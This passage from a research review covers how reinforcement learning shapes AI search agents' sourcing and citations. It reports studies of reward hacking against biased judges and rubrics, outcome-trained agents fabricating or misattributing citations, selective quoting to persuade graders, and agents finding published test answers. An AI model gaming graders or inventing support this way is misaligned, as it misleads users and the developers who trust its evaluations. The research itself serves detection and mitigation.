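The companies behind the models in Xiao and Yu's experiment all use reinforcement learning, yet the drop in score after a wrong suggestion ranged from nothing detectable to 43.5 points. Among Anthropic's models, Haiku 4.5 lost 15.2 points and the other three lost nothing measurable. Reinforcement learning alone therefore doesn't determine how much a wrong suggestion lowers a model's score. The questions and behaviours each company rewarded could still matter a great deal, but we can't tell whether they did by comparing finished models.

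Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, compared the same models before and after outcome training, in a puzzle world far simpler than the web. A key normally opens a chest 80% of the time. Occasionally the lock has changed, and only a hammer will work. If the lock has changed in a share ν of games, the probability that it has changed after k failures of the key is

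ν / (ν + (1 − ν) · 0.2ᵏ)

With ν at 5%, this probability is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. The best policy is to switch to the hammer once the probability passes about 44%, which happens after the second failure.

The researchers trained small language models from scratch on games in which the player switched about as often as these probabilities imply. Outcome training with a form of GRPO then made the models choose the option they already favoured more often. After one failure, the probability of choosing the hammer fell from 22% to 10%, and after two it rose from 56% to 77%. The reward didn't make the models keep choosing the key after repeated failures, even though the key usually wins.

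The result reversed when the original games rarely showed the switch at the right moment. When it appeared in at most 1 in 232 of those decisions, none of 90 training runs learned it, and training reduced the already small probability of switching by a quarter to a half. Success depended on the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. With about 35 such groups, a run had an even chance of learning to switch. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned it even though the switch was rare in the original games.

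Giving up a remembered or suggested answer when the evidence points against it is a search agent's equivalent of reaching for the hammer. Suppose an agent does this and gets the right answer in one attempt out of 1,000. About 0.5% of groups of five attempts would then contain a success, so it would take about 7,000 groups to produce 35 successes. The threshold varies with the training recipe, so the number is only illustrative.

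## Do graders reward reliable sources or the look of good sourcing?

A string-matching rule grades an answer without using the agent's sources. A person or language model grading a whole answer usually sees its citations, so the agent could learn from those grades to prefer good sources, but it could also learn to cite whatever makes an answer look well researched.

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) raised this worry in *WebGPT*, which describes an early search agent they trained at OpenAI. Their GPT-3 models searched with Bing, quoted passages from web pages and answered questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Contractors compared pairs of answers, and a reward model learned to predict which they would prefer. The best version of the agent wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. People preferred its answers to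 those of human demonstrators 56% of the time.

The quoted passages made grading easier, because it takes less expertise to check whether a passage supports a claim than to check whether the claim is true. But the model chose the passages, so an agent that read three pages giving 1932 for the Harrow Point Bridge and one giving 1933 could quote only the first three, and the contractor would see a well-supported answer. Nakano and colleagues warned that this rewarded a model for picking references likely to convince the contractors, even when those references didn't fairly reflect the evidence. They expected the problem to get worse with more capable models and more subjective questions.

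WebGPT's developers had only early signs of this, mainly that the model usually accepted the assumptions built into a question. They also thought their training encouraged the use of reliable sources, because Bing filters its results and the contractors' instructions emphasised trustworthy references. Yet on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, WebGPT sometimes quoted highly unreliable pages, and one of its answers stated that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

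### What people vote for

Later studies measured which features of an answer go together with winning votes. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 12,000 votes from members of the public, who asked their own questions and chose between two anonymous answers. The researchers fitted a model of this form:

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A's model − strength of B's model) + β · (normalised difference in the feature)

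The preference coefficient, β, was 0.209 for the number of citations. If the two models are equally strong, an answer one unit ahead on the normalised scale wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^−0.209), or about 55%. The table converts other coefficients in the same way.

| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning an otherwise even contest |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer | 0.334 | 58.3% |
| More citations | 0.209 | 55.2% |
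| More citations that support their claims | 0.29 | 57.2% |
| More citations that are irrelevant to their claims | 0.27 | 56.7% |
| Cites social media | 0.057 | 51.4% |
| Cites Wikipedia | −0.071 | 48.2% |

Irrelevant citations correlated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones did, so voters probably rarely opened the cited pages. This comparison covers only about 800 conversations, and a language model judged whether each page supported its claim.

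The Wikipedia result may be more reasonable than it looks. The researchers read losing answers that cited Wikipedia and found that the articles were often too broad for the question, or too old when it was about recent events. In one example, the winning answer to a question about sports news cited a news outlet's sports pages instead.

These are correlations, and voters may have been responding to something that tends to accompany citations. Models set to retrieve more material also cite more sources, so some voters may have liked the better answers that came from more research. Sonar Pro, for example, won 63.9% of its contests on its larger search setting and 57.6% on its medium one.

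Expert votes show a different pattern. In *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), researchers compare answers to questions about scientific literature. Both models receive the same 30 passages from scholarly papers, so an answer with more citations isn't the product of more searching. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 of these votes, cast by 102 researchers. They measured the diversity of an answer's citations as

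−Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the citations that go to source i. Eight citations of one paper score 0, and one citation of each of eight papers scores 3.

After adjusting for the length and content of the answers, Hou and colleagues found that an increase of one standard deviation in diversity went with a 1.8-point higher chance of winning. The same increase in the number of citations went with a 3.5-point lower chance. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons by annotators with doctoral-level expertise, the differences were +11.7 points for diversity and −6.5 points for the number of citations. Those annotators also penalised answers by 10.1 points when the citations didn't match the reference list.

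The public favoured more citations, while the experts favoured fewer. The experts know the literature and may find many references distracting, whereas the public may take them as a sign of care. The two groups also asked different kinds of questions, and the analyses adjusted for different factors.

The expert votes can't show whether experts prefer reliable publishers, because every source in SciArena is scholarly. Diversity in this sense also doesn't guarantee independence, since eight papers can all rely on one data set. Zhao and colleagues asked four researchers to compare SciArena with commercial search products, which sometimes cited blogs and media articles. The researchers considered those sources less trustworthy. Experts voting on answers from the open web might therefore favor answers that cite authoritative sources, but four people are too few to establish this.

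### Language models as judges

People are too slow and expensive to grade every attempt in a long training run, so developers often use a language model instead. Hou and colleagues gave the same pairs of answers to four open models, which could see the citations but couldn't open the cited pages. On the SciArena pairs, all four favoured diverse citations more strongly than the researchers had, by 5.2 to 7.5 points. But Skywork, the only one trained specifically as a judge, marked answers down by 12.8 points for having more citations, while two others showed no clear preference about the number.

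Hou and colleagues then damaged the reference list of one answer in each of the 169 pairs in the smaller set, leaving the answer unchanged. Shuffling the words in the titles or changing the publication years made the judges 5.9 to 20.1 points less likely to choose that answer. Swapping the web addresses, so that titles led to the wrong pages, made them only 2.0 to 4.0 points less likely to choose it, and the effect was statistically clear for just two judges. Yet wrong addresses would cause the most trouble for a reader trying to check the sources.

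The judges also reacted more strongly to a random wrong year in the past than to an impossible year in the future. Perhaps a past year made a source look outdated while a future one made it look recent, although the judges had shown no clear preference for newer citations in the SciArena pairs.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested the effect of dates more directly. They attached invented labels to two answers, asked a judge to choose, then swapped the labels and asked again. On factual questions, labelling one answer as written in 1950 and the other in 2025 shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points towards the newer label. Its explanations never mentioned the date. Explanations from Gemma and Qwen models mentioned it about half the time, but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points.

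The six judges in that study also tended to prefer answers attributed to an expert over those attributed to an ordinary person, and rarely gave this as a reason. The labels described the answers rather than the sources they cited, so the evidence about sources is indirect, but it suggests that a developer can't tell whether a judge favours certain publishers just by reading its explanations.

The problem remains even when a judge can read the sources. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* gave judges short news reports containing false claims about invented people.

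| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 accepts | phi4 accepts |
|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% |
| Three identical copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% |
| Three identical copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% |
| Ten identical copies from different outlets | 44% | 50% |

Llama 3.2 seems to respond to the number of outlets, and phi4 to both the number of outlets and repetition. Both judges accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more sensitive to wording. It accepted 76% of the claims when three outlets carried identical text and all of them when the wording differed.

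The judges could not have known which claims were false, and they accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. They erred by counting one report three times. A judge that does this would reward an agent for finding one report repeated in three places as if it had found three independent sources.

### What training does to a flawed grader

A bias in a grader matters more if training leads the model to exploit it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge to see whether this would happen. Reward hacking means earning a higher reward without doing the intended task better. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model using GRPO and the reward

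ordinary judge's score + 0.5 · b

where b is 1 if the answer contains a planted feature, such as certain words or praise of itself, and 0 if it doesn't. Recording the two parts separately showed when the model started to collect the bonus while its ordinary score stalled or fell. This happened in six of eight runs, after between 68 and 478 training steps.

The model began exploiting a bias sooner when good answers already tended to have the favoured feature. On instruction-following tasks, the favoured words were slightly more common in good answers than in bad ones, and the model began exploiting them at about step 116. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, and the model began exploiting it at about step 478. The researchers suspect that in the two runs without hacking, the model used the feature too rarely for training to reinforce it, much as models in the key-and-hammer game rarely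 learned a switch they had seldom seen.

Wang and colleagues didn't test a bias towards citations. If the same pattern holds for citations, such a bias would be easy to find, because careful answers usually already include them.

In ordinary training, nobody knows the judge's biases in advance. Researchers can look for their effects by comparing the judge used in training with stronger judges that have no influence on it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical and science questions. GPT-4o-mini decided which rubric criteria each answer met. Every 25 steps, the researchers gave the model's answers to test questions to three stronger judges: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They calculated

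exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three stronger judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

A criterion is newly credited if the training judge accepts it now but didn't at the previous check, so the rate covers only what the model has just learned to get credit for. It rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, a better training judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise over time.

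The training judges made similar mistakes in every run. They accepted a criterion when the answer met only part of it, merely implied the required point, or made a different claim on the same topic. A judge making the last kind of mistake with a search agent might accept a criterion such as "cites an official record of the opening date" because the answer cited the engineer's page on the bridge's length.

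A better judge also can't make up for a poor rubric. When the three stronger judges applied the rubric, they preferred the medical answers of the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B on 85.8% of questions. When they judged quality without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

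Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics encouraged this by rewarding what an answer included. Such criteria made up 90.2% of the weight in a sample they classified. A rubric for a search agent could easily have the same imbalance. The criterion "Cites at least three sources" is simple to write and check, but three copies of one press release would meet it, and it is hard to list every other way three sources might be unsuitable.

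### Making graders harder to exploit

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar split between judges. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, its score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge kept climbing to 72%. If the training judge were only too generous by a fixed amount, the two scores would still have risen and fallen together.

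Their remedy is to ignore a random 30–50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step, using the same subset for every attempt at a question. This makes an advantage that rests on only a few criteria less dependable. Suppose each criterion has a 50% chance of being ignored. One answer leads its group by 10 points on a single criterion, and another leads by one point on each of ten criteria. Both leads average 5 points. The first is always either 10 or 0, with a standard deviation of 5, while the second has a standard deviation of about 1.6. The researchers offer this as an intuition for why the method helps, not as an established mechanism.

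Several criteria can also reward the same thing. If three reward links, ignoring each independently with 50% probability removes the whole incentive only 12.5% of the time. Ignoring either all three or none, with the same probability, removes it half the time, and this gave better results.

Neither version changes the average reward for a shortcut, so both should slow hacking without stopping it. On science questions, the stronger judge's score late in training averaged 57.4% when the method ignored about half the criteria and 50.4% in ordinary training. The difference was smaller on medical questions, 30.1% versus 28.2%. Scores still fell from their peaks in every case.

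Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a science score of 67.5%, better than continuing with dropout. But finding the peak with the stronger judge is expensive, since it cost 20 times as much as the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper way to detect the peak, which is to measure how closely the model's ordinary answers resemble those it gives when it can see the rubric. This resemblance peaked within 100 steps of the stronger judges' score.

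Dropout had no visible effect on citations. The stronger judge marked at most 0.5% of the citation criteria as met for the 8-billion-parameter models, with or without dropout. Since these models weren't trained to search the web, we can't tell from this result whether dropout would improve a search agent's sources.

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to train a search agent. They first trained the 8-billion-parameter agent on 16,000 demonstrations, mostly of GPT-5 carrying out long or short research tasks, and then trained it with GRPO. They searched the web for each training question and had a language model write criteria based on the results. During training, the same model compared the agent's attempts and added criteria for new strengths and faults. For example, if the agent started copying retrieved text word for word to make its citations look precise, a new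 criterion could penalise that.

Reinforcement learning raised the agent's average score on four tests of long answers from 53.9% to 65.6%. To see how much the rubrics mattered, the researchers also ran shorter training, of 500 steps, with rubrics that stayed fixed:

| Rubric | ScholarQA, where citations count towards the score | Average of the three other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 73.4% | 48.5% |
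| One general rubric for all questions | 80.6% | 46.2% |
| Written for each question from a model's memory | 83.2% | 46.3% |
| Written for each question from search results | 82.8% | 48.0% |

With every rubric, the gain came from ScholarQA. The agent may have improved its citing first, or the gain may simply reflect the training questions, which in these shorter runs were all scientific and resembled those in ScholarQA. The search-based rubrics did avoid most of the loss on the other tests, and all four scores rose in the full training run.

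Adding new criteria during training raised the average by up to two more points. The agent keeps the criteria on which its attempts differ most, which may encourage hacking. Yang and colleagues found that a method that gives such criteria extra weight led to more hacking than ordinary training. *DR Tulu* also keeps replacing its criteria, which may reduce this risk. Shao and colleagues found that the runs with the highest training reward weren't always the best on outside tests, and suggest that an agent may learn the particular preferences of its training judge.

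Search-based criteria also inherit any errors in the search results, much as a gold answer inherits the errors in its source. A language model rated almost all of the specific criteria in *DR Tulu* as factual, but the same errors could have affected its ratings. A reward model trained to check where evidence comes from might catch some of these errors.

### From a grader's preference to a choice of websites

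The finished *DR Tulu* agent chooses different sources for different tasks. On ScholarQA, 90% of its tool calls went to a search engine for scientific papers, while on a test with more general questions, about 55% went to web search and browsing. These choices are sensible, but the agent could have learned them from GPT-5's demonstrations before any grader scored its answers.

No study appears to have tested whether training an agent with a grader that prefers certain sources changes which websites the agent uses. Researchers could adapt Wang and colleagues' method to test this by, for example, adding a bonus for citing well-known newspapers and comparing the sites the agent opens before and after training.

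A page containing the grader's own answers would be an extreme case of a source that earns reward without being good evidence. Nakano and colleagues imagined an agent that could fill in web forms and so edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its answer. They thought reinforcement learning would probably encourage this if the agent did it by chance. WebGPT couldn't fill in forms, but an agent doesn't need to create a page that supports its answer if somebody has already published the grader's answers.

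People post test questions online with their answers, and an agent taking the test may find them. Researchers call this search-time data contamination. It makes the agent's score overstate its research ability. If it happened in training, it could also shape the agent's habits. Suppose every attempt that opened the answer page was right, but only half of the other attempts were. The accuracy gap, Δ, would be 0.5 in favour of the answer page, and GRPO would reinforce searching for pages like it.

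Checking citations wouldn't necessarily reveal that an agent had relied on a page listing the test's answers, because the page contains exactly what the agent says it does. Developers can block the answer pages they know about, but copies may turn up at other addresses. An agent that had learned to look for such pages would gain nothing from the habit when a user asked a question that wasn't in any test.

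## When an answer is right, do its citations support it?

A right answer can come with bad citations, and a reward that depends only on the answer doesn't discourage them. A citation can fail in three ways. The source may be invented. The claim may be unsupported, meaning that the source exists but doesn't support it. Or the source may be unused, meaning that it supports the claim but the agent didn't base its answer on it. This happened when the agent took "1932" from a travel site but cited an encyclopedia.

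Researchers measure each failure differently, and every measure can err in both directions.

| Failure | Usual test | Why the test may find too many | Why the test may find too few |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source | Open the link, or look the work up in databases | Real works may be behind paywalls or missing from the databases | A real title or case name may match while the other details are wrong |
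| Unsupported claim | Ask a language model whether the cited text supports the claim | The model may reject reasonable inferences or see only part of the page | The model may miss misleading emphasis or an omitted caveat |
| Unused source | Replace the retrieved text and see whether the answer changes | An agent may use good text when it has it and fall back on memory when it doesn't | Irrelevant text may confuse an agent that was answering from memory |

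### Training that raises accuracy and weakens citations

The clearest evidence that outcome reward can make citations worse comes from medicine. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to search clinical guidelines, research abstracts and a database of medical facts. Before answering, the agent writes a short evidence summary in which every sentence should cite a numbered search result.

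The researchers first fine-tuned the model on 38,000 demonstrations, keeping only those with right answers and well-supported summaries. They then applied GRPO in two versions. One based the reward only on whether the answer was right. The other added a "faithfulness gate", which withholds the reward for a right answer unless the cited results support every claim in the summary. They repeated the experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model.

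| Model and training | Accuracy | Fabricated claims |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, demonstrations only | 69.6% | 16.5% |
| 7 billion, then outcome reward | 74.6% | 31.8% |
| 7 billion, then gated reward | 75.1% | 4.7% |
| 14 billion, demonstrations only | 73.5% | 15.2% |
| 14 billion, then outcome reward | 77.8% | 30.5% |
| 14 billion, then gated reward | 78.4% | 4.3% |

Both versions started from the same fine-tuned model, so the training caused the rise in fabrication.

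"Fabricated" has a broad meaning here. GPT-5.5 read the summaries for 800 questions and counted a claim as fabricated if it had no citation or if none of its cited results supported it. A true statement from memory with no citation therefore counts. GPT-5.5 was also stricter than physicians about claims that needed a small inference, accepting 68% of them where physicians accepted 82%. But missing citations can't be the whole explanation. Two physicians checked 300 claims that did have citations, and found 29.9% unsupported for the outcome-trained agent and 5.2% for the gated one. (The sample deliberately included extra suspect claims, so these aren't overall rates.)

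In one of the paper's examples, a man with newly diagnosed diabetes has had a heart attack. The outcome-trained agent searched once, found a guideline, and recommended the right pair of drugs. It then wrote, without a citation, that one of them had cut major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The trial found 38% fewer cardiovascular deaths but only 14% fewer major events. Even with this error, the agent would have earned the full outcome reward. The gated agent recommended the same drugs, but it looked up the trial and reported the figure correctly.

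During outcome training, an overall quality score averaged over five criteria rose from 3.42 to 3.65 out of 5, while its factual support component fell from 3.25 to 2.82. A developer who looked only at the overall score could easily miss this decline.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the agents used their sources. They replaced each agent's search results with results for a different question, or with a notice that nothing was found, and measured accuracy again.

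| Search results | Demonstrations only | Outcome reward | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| From a different question | 61.3% | 69.4% | 58.5% |
| None | 57.9% | 67.8% | 54.6% |

(The top row matches the averages over the full test sets, and the other rows appear to cover only the 800 questions, so comparing agents within a row is safer than comparing rows.)

Outcome training raised accuracy by 5 points with normal search results and by 10 points with no results. The agent seems to have become better at answering from memory, or at least more willing to. When it answers from memory, the reward no longer depends on what it writes in the evidence summary, so the habits it learned from the demonstrations can fade. This resembles the result on Bamboogle, where an agent trained with the *Search-R1* recipe gave more right answers but found support for fewer of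 them.

### How the gate works

The full reward is

R = correct · gate + 0.5 · F + 0.2 · V − 0.1 · (searches / 8)

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and V is the share of searches that return relevant text. F measures support. A small language model estimates, for each claim, the probability that a cited result supports it. If every claim scores above 0.7, F is the average score and the gate is 1. If any claim scores lower, F is −0.5 and the gate is 0.

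Suppose an agent makes three claims. Leaving out the two small terms for searching, its reward would be:

| Answer | Support for the claims | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | All score 0.9 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Right | One has no citation | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| Wrong | All score 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

With the gate, the agent gets a higher reward for a wrong answer with good support than for a right answer with one unsupported claim. This removes the incentive to answer from memory. Fabrication was 12.8% when the researchers removed only the gate, and 28.5% when they also removed F.

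An agent could also lower its fabrication rate by saying very little. To check for this, physicians listed the claims that a good summary of the available evidence should contain. On a scale from 0 to 100, the match between the agent's claims and that list fell from 65.1 to 58.7 with outcome training and rose to 82.6 with the gate. So the gated agent wasn't avoiding fabrication by leaving things out.

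The gate did not reduce accuracy when the search worked. When given results from the wrong question, the gated agent was 11 points less accurate than the outcome-trained one. This is to be expected of an agent that depends on its evidence, but it makes the quality of that evidence more important. The gate checks a claim only against the retrieved text, so a claim copied from a false page would pass. This matters less in a collection of guidelines and research abstracts than it would on the open web.

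Medical exam questions may also exaggerate the effect of outcome training. A model can often answer them from memory, and most of these were multiple choice. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents would rely more on what they retrieve in areas they know less about, such as rare diseases.

### Whether the reasoning follows the search results

Many search agents give short answers without citations, so researchers have to look for gaps elsewhere in the trajectory. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, propose three measures of "faithfulness", each covering one link in the chain from thought to answer:

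- Think-search faithfulness is whether a query follows from the reasoning just before it.
- Information-think faithfulness is whether the reasoning after a search makes proper use of the results.
- Think-answer faithfulness is whether the last piece of reasoning supports the final answer.

They applied these to released 7-billion-parameter versions of Search-R1 and ReSearch. The table gives results on Natural Questions, where most questions are about single facts, and HotpotQA, which requires linking facts from different articles.

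| Agent | Test set | Think-search | Information-think | Think-answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | Natural Questions | 93.5% | 68.5% | 80.8% |
| Search-R1 | HotpotQA | 81.7% | 56.4% | 77.4% |
| ReSearch | Natural Questions | 86.9% | 70.7% | 87.7% |
| ReSearch | HotpotQA | 80.8% | 58.6% | 91.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged both agents weakest at using what they had retrieved. It was told to mark down reasoning that ignored, contradicted or went beyond the results. This probably makes the agents look somewhat worse than they are, because ignoring a useless result can be sensible. The judgement can also be too generous, since a model may have already settled on an answer and then written reasoning that fits the page.

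The scores also depend heavily on the test. The think-answer figures come from checking whether the answer's wording appears in the reasoning. When Zhou and colleagues instead used a model trained to recognise logical support, Search-R1's score on HotpotQA fell from 77.4% to 46.1%. They preferred the wording check because the model-based check often rejected short answers that followed from the reasoning.

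These scores were measured only after training, so they can't show that outcome reward made the agents less faithful. Comparing two versions of Search-R1 gives some indication of how much the reward matters. The second version, trained with an extra reward for correct formatting, was about as accurate on HotpotQA as the first (43.6% against 43.3%), but its information-think score was only 23.6%. It often moved from search results to the next query without commenting on what it had read. It may still have used the results, but anyone checking its reasoning would have found little evidence of that.

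Zhou and colleagues then trained their own version of Search-R1 with a reward of 1 for an exact match and a bonus of up to 0.05 for information-think faithfulness. Average faithfulness over seven test sets rose from 60.8% to 69.7%, and accuracy from 43.1% to 44.7%. The same model scored faithfulness for both the bonus and these results, so some of the gain in faithfulness may come from the agent learning what that model scores highly. *MedAgent-R1* largely avoids this problem by using different judge models for training and testing.

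The timing of the bonus also mattered. The researchers introduced it only after the first pass through the training questions. When they applied it from the start, faithfulness reached 76.6% but accuracy was 43.3%, and they concluded that the agent had learned to exploit the bonus.

### Invented sources as a possible form of reward hacking

The agent in *MedAgent-R1* cited numbered search results, so it had little room to invent a source. A model that answers without searching can make up a whole paper or court case. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asks whether models do this because post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining) rewards answers that look well sourced.

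Naboulsi registered the predictions and the analysis before querying any model. The study has 900 questions about US federal case law, science and medicine. A third have well-known sources, a third have real but rarely cited sources, and a third have no correct source at all. Naboulsi tested twelve checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training, on every question. Each of three model families supplied one checkpoint from before post-training and three from successive stages of it. Naboulsi later added three more checkpoints.

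On questions with obscure sources, an estimated 4.8% of answers contained a fabricated citation before post-training, compared with 56.7% at the end of it. With all fifteen checkpoints, the estimates were 8.1% and 44.8%.

Much of this difference arises because models rarely cite anything before post-training, so they have little opportunity to invent a source. In one family, 5.3% of answers contained a citation before post-training and 76.3% did at the end. Most of the rise had also occurred by the end of supervised fine-tuning, before the stages that use preferences or rewards.

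The strongest result comes from changing the prompt but not the model. The table shows the estimated share of answers, across all questions, that contain a fabricated citation.

| Twelve checkpoints | Question only | Asked for at least two citations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| After post-training | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

The two changes differ by 47.8 points, or 41.5 points with all fifteen checkpoints. Answer length explains only part of this difference. When the prompt asked for a longer answer and didn't mention citations, the post-trained models fabricated citations in about 45% of answers. The fall in fabrication among models without post-training is less reliable, because those models mostly stopped citing. Fabrication also rose from 47.8% to 71.7% in one of the added checkpoints, Qwen2.5-72B, which its developer released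 as a base model.

Naboulsi reasoned that if models fabricate because fabrication is rewarded, post-training should increase it most on questions with obscure sources, where the incentive is strongest. But with twelve checkpoints, the rise on those questions was statistically indistinguishable from the rise on questions with well-known sources, and with fifteen it was if anything slightly smaller.

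Naboulsi also built a simple preference model to stand in for a careless grader. The model used only surface features, such as the number of citations and whether the authors and journals sounded plausible, and had no information about whether a source existed. It scored post-trained answers above earlier ones 86% of the time, nearly all because of the number of citations. When both answers had the same number, it scored the post-trained one higher 51.6% of the time, close to chance.

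This shows that a grader that counted citations would favour the models that fabricate more. It doesn't show that any developer used such a grader, although public votes in *Search Arena* leaned towards answers with more citations. The preference model was also trained on an even mix of post-trained answers and earlier ones. If it learned only to tell the two apart, its 86% reflects how the answers differ more than what graders like.

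Naboulsi's own conclusion is "possibly, but not proven". The same results could occur because a model that has learned to follow instructions will supply citations when asked, even if it cannot check them. Separating the two explanations would require changing the reward during training.

The exact rates are also uncertain. A language model with web access made the final decision about citations that the databases couldn't confirm. Naboulsi was the only person who labelled the sample used to check it, and by those labels about 22% of the citations the model called fabricated were not. For court cases, the model may instead have missed fabricated citations by finding the case name and not checking the rest of the reference. The study also can't measure how often real works fail to support the answer, because the final data contain no citations marked that way.

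Search agents have less need to invent sources, since they can cite pages they have just retrieved. But they may still be under pressure to supply citations, which could lead them to cite a real page for a claim it doesn't support. *MedAgent-R1* trains the same starting model with different rewards, the kind of comparison Naboulsi calls for, and finds that the reward affects how well an agent's citations support its claims. However, its outcome reward didn't count citations, so it leaves open whether a grader that scores cited answers higher causes fabrication.

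### Audits of commercial models

Tests of commercial systems suggest that working links to relevant pages are now common and that support for specific claims is much less so. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, gave 14 models web search and had them write cited reports in response to research questions. A program extracted each claim and the page it cited. The researchers then tested whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the claim. These are some of their results:

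| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks on a few links and sees pages about the right subject would therefore get too favourable an impression.

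The support scores are probably too low, for three reasons. The language model judging the citations failed a citation if the page contradicted the claim, didn't mention it, or left it uncertain. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to all the preceding uncited sentences, whether or not the agent meant it to cover them. The program also paired each claim with each cited page separately, so a claim that combined facts from two pages could fail against both. The test for working links has a similar bias, since it counts paywalled pages as broken.

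When Onweller and colleagues raised the maximum number of tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported their claims fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers suggest that models mix up facts when they have read too many sources. Longer research may also produce more sentences that combine several pages, which this scoring method penalises. Training an agent that stops too early to search longer could therefore make its citations less dependable.

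*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), led by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, is the largest audit of news answers. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing was the most common cause. 31% of answers had sourcing problems (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026), and 20% had major errors of accuracy (EBU, 2025).

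The category "sourcing problems" covers more than the three citation failures. A companion toolkit from the EBU and BBC lists invented links under it, but also hard-to-reach sources and agency stories credited to the wrong outlet. An answer could therefore have a sourcing problem even if every page it cited supported it. The broadcasters also have an interest in how assistants credit their work, and the EBU is pressing regulators to act on the findings.

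The figures are more than a year old, and the assistants were already improving. In the part of the study comparable to an earlier BBC test, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%.

In the audit, 76% of Gemini's answers had significant problems, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, largely because of poor sourcing. Audits like this measure only error rates, so they can't show whether Gemini's training reward was responsible.

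## Which sources do AI search products cite, and how varied are they?

A citation can support its claim and still come from a poor source, and an answer with many citations may draw on the same few sites as other answers. Since 2025, several audits have recorded which sites AI search products cite. On average, the products give fewer links than a page of ordinary search results, and many of those links lead to pages that ordinary search ranks low or leaves out. Whether they draw on a wider range of sites overall than ordinary search does depends on the product, the questions and the measure.

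### Four measures of variety

The number of sites cited per answer is the simplest measure of variety, but it can mislead because it misses repetition across answers. Suppose two products each answer thousands of questions about bridges. Product A cites the same five travel sites in every answer, while Product B cites one site per answer, picked at random from 50. A single answer from A looks more varied, but B uses ten times as many sites overall.

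Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Web search in Latin America*, capture this difference with the effective number of outlets. Take two answers at random, then pick one outlet at random from each. The chance that both picks are the same outlet is

C = average over all pairs of answers of |Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ| / (|Sᵢ| · |Sⱼ|)

where Sᵢ is the set of outlets in answer i. The effective number of outlets is 1/C. Any two of Product A's answers share all five sites, so C is 5/(5 · 5), or 1/5, and the effective number is 5. Two of Product B's answers match about one time in 50, so its effective number is about 50.

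The Gini index measures how unequally a product spreads its citations over the sites it cites:

G = (average difference in citations between two sites) / (2 · average citations per site)

The Gini index, G, is 0 when every site gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 when a few sites get nearly all of them. If four sites receive 1, 1, 1 and 7 citations, the average difference over all 16 ordered pairs (counting each site paired with itself) is 2.25 and the average per site is 2.5, so G is 2.25 / (2 × 2.5), or 0.45. A low Gini index doesn't mean that a product uses many sites. Product A would score 0 because it cites its five sites equally often.

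Researchers often compare the sources two systems cite using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of pages cited by both systems divided by the number cited by at least one. If each system cites nine pages and three of them are the same, the similarity is 3/15, or 0.2.

None of these measures shows whether the sources are independent.

### Fewer links, and different ones

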